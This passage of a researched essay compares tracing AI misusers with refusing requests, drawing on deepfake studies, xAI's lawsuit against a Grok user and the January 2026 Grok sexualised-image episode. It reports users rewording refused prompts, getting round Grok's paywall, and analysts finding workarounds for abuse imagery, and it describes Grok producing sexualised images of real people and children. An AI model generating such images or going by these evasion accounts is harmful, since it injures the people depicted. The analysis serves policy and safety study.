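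They used a method called *synthetic control*. The sites have many sections for other kinds of pornography, which the bill should have affected much less. For each deepfake section, the researchers found the weighted mix of other sections that best matched its weekly activity before the bill passed:

estimate for week t = w₁y₁(t) + w₂y₂(t) + … + wₙyₙ(t)

where y₁(t) is the activity in the first comparison section that week, and the weights w are not negative and add up to 1. They then used the same weights to estimate what the deepfake section would have done over the next 23 weeks without the bill or the closure. The effect is the gap between the real activity and this estimate.

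To check whether a gap could be due to chance, they repeated the calculation for each comparison section as if it had been the one affected. The last column gives the deepfake section's rank by the size of each estimate's error after the event relative to its error before.

| Section | What they counted | Average weekly gap | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4chan, adult requests | Posts | +3,294 | 1st of 10 |
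| Website A, deepfakes | Posts | +737 | 1st of 27 |
| Website A, deepfakes | Newly active contributors | +111 | 1st of 27 |
| Website B, "AI-generated" | Posts | +103 | 1st of 51 |
| Website B, "AI-generated" | Newly active contributors | +11 | 1st of 56 |
| Website B, "Fakes" | Posts | +17 | 23rd of 43 |
| Website B, "Celebrities" | Posts | −65 | 8th of 48 |

Activity rose in three of the five sections and showed no clear change in the other two. The evidence for an increase is weakest for 4chan, because ranking first out of ten would happen by chance one time in ten.

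Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro conclude that users mainly moved from one site to another. Their data can't show whether the total rose or fell, because they measured three sites that people might move to, but not all the sites they might have left. Migration from MrDeepfakes may not explain all of the increase, though, because its 48,734 posts over seven years average about 134 a week, far fewer than the increase on Website A alone.

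The bill and the closure also came too close together to separate their effects. On Website A, activity began to diverge from the estimate in March, around a deadline under Britain's Online Safety Act, and 4chan was offline for 11 days in April. Some users of Website B may have changed how they labelled their posts. Better image and video generators could also have increased deepfake posting without any change in the law, and in a comparison with ordinary pornography, that growth would look like an effect of the bill.

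The bill allowed a penalty but didn't make anyone easier to find, which is what matters most for tracing. If the certainty of being caught matters more than the severity of the penalty, we should expect a small effect. The study is therefore good evidence that announcing a penalty is not enough, but it doesn't test what would happen if users believed that investigators could identify them.

Comments from 4chan suggest that many users didn't believe it. *It Takes a Forum* (Medeiros, Kohno and colleagues, 2026) analysed 282,154 comments from another of its boards between June and November 2025. Users knew about the Act but often dismissed it. When one asked in October whether anybody had been arrested, another answered no, and the first conviction came six months later.

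A few did become more careful. Some moved their more extreme pictures to Session, an encrypted messaging app, because they thought the law didn't cover it. According to another user, one prolific supplier of custom models shared them only through a file-sharing network "because he is American". As with the hackers, the threat seems to have changed how these people offended without stopping them.

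### xAI sues a user

On July 14, 2026, Elon Musk's xAI sued Terry Harwood, a 67-year-old from South Carolina, in a federal court in Texas. It accuses him of using its chatbot Grok to turn ordinary photographs of adults and children into sexual images. The Next Web's *xAI’s first lawsuit against a user tests who is responsible for what Grok makes* (2026) says this is understood to be the first time an AI company has sued a user over what its own system produced. Microsoft's earlier case concerned stolen API keys.

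xAI's complaint against Harwood opens with a warning that Musk posted in January, during the scandal over Grok's sexualised pictures of real people. Tech Brew's *xAI sues a man for misusing Grok* (2026) quotes Musk as writing that anyone making illegal content with Grok would "suffer the same consequences as if they upload illegal content". By xAI's account, the threat did not deter Harwood. Engadget's *xAI sues Grok user for generating nonconsensual sexualized deepfakes* (2026) reports that he allegedly used two accounts from December 8, 2025 until February 18, 2026, and kept rewording requests that Grok refused. The complaint also alleges that he opened the accounts under false identities, which suggests that he had thought about being identified and expected a false name to prevent it.

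These are allegations, and it is not known whether Harwood saw Musk's post. South Carolina has separately charged Harwood with eight counts of sexual exploitation of a minor. xAI wants damages, a permanent ban, and repayment of its costs if Harwood's alleged victims sue the company. The last demand suggests that xAI has a motive besides deterrence, since it is defending several cases over who is responsible for Grok's pictures.

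### How likely is a sanction?

The lawsuit also contains rare figures on what happens to offenders. According to the complaint, quoted in *Musk's xAI sues Grok user over sexualized 'deepfakes'* (Brittain, 2026), xAI had suspended 52,222 accounts in 2026 and sent 73,604 reports to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children, resulting in at least 244 arrests. That is about one arrest for every 300 reports, or one for every 214 suspended accounts. OpenAI sent more reports in the first half of the year, but its transparency page doesn't give the number of arrests.

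The ratio is only a rough guide to the risk an offender runs, for reasons that pull in both directions:

- Investigations take time, so reports from this year may still lead to arrests. The company may also not hear about every arrest, especially abroad.
- The legal duty to report produces duplicates and false alarms, as Umbach and colleagues note.
- Reports cover only what the company noticed. One complaint against xAI, described in *Lawsuit*, an Ars Technica article, alleges that a man made 7,000 sexual images from a photograph of a child and that only one prompt triggered a report.
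- The figures come from xAI, which chose to publish them in a case it had brought itself.

Plausible corrections can change the answer a great deal. If half the reports were duplicates or mistakes, and half of the rest concerned people whom police could not reach, there would be one arrest for every 75 remaining reports. If, instead, Grok's filters reported only one prohibited request in ten, the original ratio would mean one arrest for every 3,000 such requests. Somebody who made 100 requests would then face a risk of

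1 − (1 − 1/3,000)¹⁰⁰ ≈ 3%

assuming that each request carried the same separate risk.

Even a one-in-300 chance of arrest should deter a person who weighs the odds, because the harm from an arrest for child abuse images can easily be 300 times what they hoped to gain. Thousands of people apparently took the risk, which suggests they thought the chance was much lower or didn't think about it.

The chance is probably even lower for the councillor's picture. American companies must report apparent child abuse material, but they have no such duty for a political fake or a blackmail letter, so an investigation usually starts only if the victim complains. The most likely sanction is a suspended account, which matters little if the user can open another.

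### Who is hardest to deter

A user in a country that won't cooperate with the investigation has little to fear from being traced, even perfectly. Microsoft named suspects in Iran and Vietnam in its case over stolen keys, but naming suspects doesn't ensure their arrest. Medeiros and colleagues found 4chan users who said they were posting from the United States, Britain and elsewhere, and warn that people in countries with weaker laws can supply content that people elsewhere no longer dare to make.

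Impulsive people may not consider the risk of being traced at all. Since 2023, nearly 90 schools in 28 countries have reported pupils using AI to make sexual pictures of classmates, according to Medeiros and colleagues. A teenager who does this as a joke is unlikely to have read the terms of service. A warning shown just before the picture appears is more likely to be read, and the fake-website experiments suggest that it would stop some people. But those experiments excluded minors, and Prichard and colleagues cite an earlier study in which adolescents rated a warning that "police may be called" as less effective than adults did.

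Some people who don't expect to be found are wrong, such as a user who relies on a false name but pays with their own card. Others are right because they run a model on their own computer. Cui, Wu and Zhang (2026) examined sexual deepfakes posted on 4chan's adult requests board in early 2026 in *From Celebrities to Anyone*. They attributed over 42% of the images to Stable Diffusion models and about two thirds of the videos to Wan. Anyone can download and run these models without leaving a provider log.

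Having this alternative means that a person whom tracing frightens away from one service may still make the picture. They give up only if

p₁c > g₁ and p₂c + e > g₂

where 1 stands for the traceable service, 2 for a model on their own computer, and e for the trouble of setting it up. For somebody who already has the software, e is close to zero, so tracing only changes which tool they use. For an angry colleague who has never installed a model and wants a picture of the councillor tonight, e may be large enough to end the matter.

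## Tracing compared with refusing

If an image service refuses to draw a councillor taking an envelope of cash, there is no picture to trace. The refusal can come from the model or from a filter around it. Few services have visibly switched from threatening users to refusing their requests, but Grok came close in January 2026.

### The Grok pictures

Grok has an account on X, Elon Musk's social network. At the time, anyone on X could reply to someone else's photograph and ask Grok to alter it. The request and the altered picture appeared publicly beside the requester's account name, so finding the requesting account required no watermark, log search or warrant.

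In the New York Times report *Elon Musk's Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images*, Conger, Freedman and Thompson (2026) counted the images Grok posted, using data from a company that collects posts on X. AI Forensics, a European non-profit, studied what the images showed. For *Grok Unleashed*, its researcher Bouchaud (2026) used Google's Gemini model to classify 20,000 of them. AI Forensics measured again two weeks later for a policy brief, *AI-generated Image Abuse* (2026).

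| Date | What happened | What researchers counted |
|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | Requests to undress people spread on X | 311,762 images of all kinds from December 22 to 30; 53% of a sample from December 25 to January 1 showed people in minimal attire |
| December 31 | Musk posted a Grok picture of himself in a bikini | More than 4.4 million images from December 31 to January 8 |
| January 3 | Musk warned users of consequences | About 6,700 sexualised images an hour, over 24 hours early the following week |
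| January 8 or 9 (reports differ) | X limited image requests to paying users | Paying users' share of images rose from 22% to nearly 100% |
| January 14 | X announced a block on undressing edits | Under 10% of images from January 13 and 14 showed people in minimal attire |

The hourly figure comes from Genevieve Oh, an independent deepfake researcher, whose finding Bloomberg Law reported in *Musk's Grok AI Generated Thousands of Undressed Images Per Hour* (2026).

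### After the warning alone

For five or six days, X relied on the warning while Grok went on granting requests. Conger and colleagues put the peak at nearly 600,000 images a day, which is enough to work out a minimum for the days after the warning. The three days before January 3 can have produced at most 1.8 million images:

4.4 million − (3 × 600,000) = 2.6 million images from January 3 to 8

That is at least 433,000 a day, over twelve times the average for the nine days before Musk's bikini picture. Oh's count is lower. She found that 85% of Grok's images were sexualised, which implies a total of about 190,000 a day. Neither count suggests that the warning ended the craze.

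The warning may still have deterred some people, since nobody knows how many images there would have been without it. But it was weak, because Musk had joined in the joke three days earlier and users had not seen anybody punished. He also threatened only people who made illegal content, and a bikini edit may be legal where the user lives. Public account names and a vague threat did not stop mass misuse, but a credible threat might have worked better.

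### What the paywall changed

When X restricted image requests to paying subscribers, it limited the tool to people whose payment details it held and shut out everybody else. Associated Press' *Musk's Grok chatbot restricts image generation after global backlash to sexualized deepfakes* (2026) noted a visible drop in explicit pictures on the first day. But if paying users had gone on exactly as before and nobody new had subscribed, the total would still have fallen by 78%, without anyone fearing identification.

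X already had its paying users' payment details, but this did not stop them from making 22% of the images in AI Forensics' data. If that share held for all nine days, they requested nearly a million images. In *Lawmakers and victims criticize the choice to limit Grok's AI image generation* (Nolan, 2026), Ashley St. Clair, a commentator whose photographs users had sexualised, said that many of the accounts targeting her were already verified subscribers. Nolan also quotes the deepfake expert Henry Ajder, who doubted that payment would identify offenders because false details and temporary payment methods are easy to get.

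The restriction leaked, too. According to Tech Brew (2026), people found simple ways around it within hours.

### What the block changed

The block appears to have caused the fall from 53% to under 10%, but this is uncertain because AI Forensics collected its second sample on January 13 and 14, and X announced the block on January 14. X may have introduced the filters before announcing them. The craze may also have been fading, or paying users may have had different tastes.

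We can test that last explanation. Suppose paying users never changed their behaviour, so that under 10% of their images had always shown minimal attire. For the overall share to have been 53%, the figure for everybody else must have been at least

(0.53 − 0.22 × 0.10) / 0.78 ≈ 65%

New filters are the more likely explanation for the fall, because a gap that wide, though possible, fits poorly with St. Clair's account. AI Forensics also interprets the fall as a sign that X had added safeguards.

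*Musk's xAI curbs sexually explicit image generation in Grok* (Kapoor, 2026) reported that the block also applied to paying subscribers. But the block was narrow. Conger and colleagues found that Grok now mostly ignored requests for bikinis but still put women in leotards and one-piece swimsuits. xAI also left Grok's own app and website unblocked. AI Forensics examined 2,000 conversations with Grok on January 19, and the overwhelming majority of the content showed nudity or sexual activity. In June, IBTimes UK's *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge* (2026) reported that explicit material was still there.

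The website's users also escaped tracing. In January, analysts at the Centre for Information Resilience (CIR), a non-profit that investigates online abuse, found that the site required no login, bank card or identity check. CIR's *Grok'd* describes how one analyst used the site to alter a childhood photograph of themselves to show them in a bikini.

### Twenty accounts that could be found

CIR also looked at who was making requests on X, using keyword searches to collect more than 1,600 requests in one hour on January 7. It found that a few prolific accounts were responsible for a substantial part of the abuse. It found at least a rough location for 16 of the 20 most active accounts. They were spread over at least ten countries, and one that claimed to be in the United States had connected through the Russian version of the app. Only six of the 20 had joined in 2025, although CIR had expected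 to find throwaway accounts.

An outside group could find repeat offenders, and often their countries, in a few days. X could have traced them further using email addresses, payments and login records. CIR recommends that platforms watch high-volume users first, which makes sense because suspending one of them prevents more pictures than suspending a casual user.

The 20,000 images in Bouchaud's sample came from about 8,500 users, so action against twenty accounts would still have left most requesters unaffected. By July, xAI's reports had led to at least 244 arrests. Filters can cover every user at once, including those in countries whose police would never answer a request.

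### Where the two tools differ

| | Tracing | Refusing |
|---|---|---|
| Timing | After the content exists, unless fear of it deters the requester | Before the content exists |
| What gets past it | Removed marks, expired logs, false identities, users beyond the law's reach | Reworded requests, harmless-looking requests, routes without a filter |
| Cost to lawful users | Stored records that others may search or steal | Blocked or worse answers |
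| Cost of a false alarm | Somebody may lose an account or face arrest | Somebody doesn't get a picture or an answer |
| Harm already done | Can lead to removal, damages or punishment | Can't undo anything |

A service has to decide whether to refuse when it receives a request, and it may know very little at that point. A picture of a councillor accepting a bouquet is harmless until somebody adds a caption about bribery. Tracing starts after content has caused trouble, when investigators can see how people used it. It can also cover misuse that nobody thought to write a filter for.

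More than half of the Grok requests CIR collected used repeated wording whose only purpose was to undress or degrade somebody, so even a crude phrase filter could have stopped many of them beforehand, with almost no effect on other users. Such filters need upkeep, since CIR's analysts took 15 minutes on January 9 to find two workarounds for making child abuse material. *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act* (Vergnolle, 2026) cites reports that Grok's safety team had only two or three people for most of 2025.

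Some of the damage also could not be undone, because identifying the requester does not remove copies that other people have saved. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, found 101 sexualised images of children in a random sample of 20,000 Grok pictures and estimated that Grok had made more than 23,000 such images in 11 days. According to Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images*, 29% of the 101 images were still on X on January 15. Even after X removed a post, anyone with the image's direct address could still open the image.

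### A calculation of expected harm

To see when each tool does better, suppose that people make N harmful attempts a year and that each success causes harm H. Then

yearly cost with refusal = N(1 − r)H + W

yearly cost with tracing = N(1 − d)(1 − u)H + A

Here r is the share of attempts that refusal permanently stops, and W is the harm from wrongly refusing lawful users. For tracing, d is the share of attempts it deters, u is the share of the remaining harm that catching offenders repairs, and A is the harm from accusing innocent people.

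The following values are invented. Refusal stops 80% of attempts, while tracing deters 30%. Tracing repairs 10% of the remaining harm in the first two cases and none in the third. It also leads to 20 false accusations a year, which cost $50,000 each, or $1 million a year in total.

1. *Fake pictures.* There are 10,000 attempts a year, each causing $2,000 of harm. The filter also wrongly refuses 100,000 lawful requests, at $20 each.
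2. *Security questions.* The attempts and the harm are the same, but each of the 100,000 wrong refusals holds up professional work and costs $200.
3. *A catastrophe.* There is a 1% chance each year of one attempt that would cause $1 trillion of harm. Wrong refusals cost as much as in the second case.

| Case | Neither tool | Refusal | Tracing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fake pictures | $20 million | $6 million | $13.6 million |
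| Security questions | $20 million | $24 million | $13.6 million |
| Catastrophe | $10 billion | $2.02 billion | $7 billion |

Refusal works better than tracing for the fake pictures because the filter rarely blocks anything valuable. For the security questions, refusal is worse than having no safeguard. With these values, tracing becomes the better choice once a wrong refusal costs more than $96.

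In the catastrophe case, wrong refusals would have to cost about $5 billion a year before tracing became the better choice. The 30% is also generous there, because punishment can't grow with the harm. If offenders have a one-in-five chance of being caught, a $10,000 penalty costs them $2,000 on average, which equals the full harm of one fake picture. The equivalent penalty for the catastrophe is $5 trillion, which nobody can pay, and prison doesn't deter a person who expects to die in the attack.

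People can try again after a refusal, which weakens it as a safeguard. If a filter stops each prompt with a probability of 80%, independently of the others, someone who rewords a request ten times has an 89% chance of getting through at least once. So r has to describe people who give up or fail altogether, and it may be much lower than the filter's measured success rate on single prompts. Account records help because they let a service suspend an account after three refusals, which cuts the chance to 49% if the person can't open another. The refused prompts also stay in the log for a while, as evidence of what the user was trying to do.

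### The best case for each

Tracing is most useful when the same request can serve a good or a bad purpose. Suppose a hospital's security engineer asks a model to write a program that exploits a flaw in the hospital's patient database, to check whether last night's repair worked. A blackmailer who wants the patient records might type the same words. The two differ in who they are and whether the hospital agreed to the test, and neither fact is in the prompt. A filter strict enough to stop the blackmailer also stops the engineer, who may then leave the flaw open for longer. A service that answers both and keeps good records helps the engineer now and gives the police a lead if the hospital is attacked.

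The case for refusing is strongest where no later sanction can undo the harm, as with instructions for spreading a disease or sexual pictures of children. St. Clair objected to the paywall on similar grounds, saying it left victims to report the abuse and the police to track people down. Refuge, a British domestic abuse charity, accepted that the paywall might make offenders slightly easier to trace but found little comfort in that because so few cases of intimate image abuse end in conviction.

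For intimate images, European law now favors refusing over tracing. Since December 2, 2026, the EU has banned AI systems that generate realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their consent, or child sexual abuse material. According to the law firm Orrick's summary, *EU AI Act Update* (2026), the ban covers systems built for this purpose and also general systems where such output is foreseeable and reproducible because they lack "reasonable, proportionate and effective safeguards". Logging who made a request doesn't make the output harder to reproduce, so tracing alone seems unlikely to satisfy the ban. Vergnolle questions whether Europe needed another rule. When the ban took effect, the European Commission was still investigating X over Grok under the older Digital Services Act.

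### Refusing strangers and answering people the provider knows

A provider can also refuse risky requests by default and answer them only for users who have verified their identity. OpenAI's Daybreak programme for security researchers works this way, and it relaxes GPT-6 Astra's safeguards only for members at its higher level. OpenAI wants to know more about users when a model could give an attacker more help.

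The hospital engineer would then get an answer, while the blackmailer would have to pass the check under a real name, steal a member's login and key, or find another tool. If a member misused the model, investigators would start with a verified identity instead of a free email address.

Grok's paywall implemented only half of this design. It gave X more information about its users, but anyone could get access for $8 a month without explaining why they wanted the pictures. Few professions, if any, seem to need fake images of strangers undressed, so verified access would have protected little legitimate work.

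In the example of the security questions, suppose verification spares nine in ten of the people the filter would have wrongly refused, but lets through an extra 5% of the attempted misuse. The remaining harm rises from $4 million to $5 million, while the cost of wrong refusals falls from $20 million to $2 million. The total is $7 million before the cost of the checks, compared with $24 million for refusal and $13.6 million for tracing.

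The same arrangement fails in the catastrophe case. Sparing nine in ten lawful users still saves only $18 million, while letting through another 5% of attempts adds $500 million a year in expected harm. The arrangement would break even only if the checks let through no more than about 0.2%. A biology programme might therefore help a verified virologist with ordinary laboratory work that the public filter blocks by mistake, but still refuse everyone the few answers that would most help somebody build a weapon.

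Verified access also leaves people out. A student who finds a flaw, or a researcher without an employer or an accepted passport, may ask the same question as the hospital engineer and be refused like any unverified user. Some of these people, such as a dissident testing the security of a government's surveillance app, have good reasons not to identify themselves.

### When the request goes somewhere else

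Both tools lose some of their value if people turn to a model on their own computer. If a share m of the people whom refusal stops get what they wanted elsewhere, the share of harm it really prevents is

r × (1 − m)

With r at 80% and m at 50%, that is 40%. The same factor applies to tracing, and cuts its 30% to 15%.

The Grok episode suggests that m is well below 100% for casual users. Other tools for undressing people in images had existed for years, yet Nolan reports that the five leading websites for sexualised deepfakes averaged 79 new images an hour while Grok was making 6,700. Huge numbers of people used Grok once it was free and took only a single reply, and most of them had probably never used the alternatives. The figure for the websites leaves out pictures that people make at home and keep to themselves, so the true gap is smaller.

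A determined person faces fewer obstacles, and may not even need to install anything. Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro read 1,000 opening posts from 4chan's adult requests board and found that 86.1% asked someone to make fake sexual images, often of a girlfriend, co-worker or classmate. Other users then make the pictures, and Cui and colleagues traced many of the board's images to models that anyone can download. A man whom Grok refuses can post the photograph there instead. His post leaves no request at any AI company, and the stranger who makes the picture may not know his name.

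For the most dangerous requests, displacement depends on how capable open models are. If no open model can answer a request, someone refused by the large companies has nowhere else to go, and m is close to zero. m rises as open models catch up with commercial ones, so a refusal may only delay the harm by the months it takes them to catch up. For a software flaw, that delay can give the hospital enough time to install the fix.
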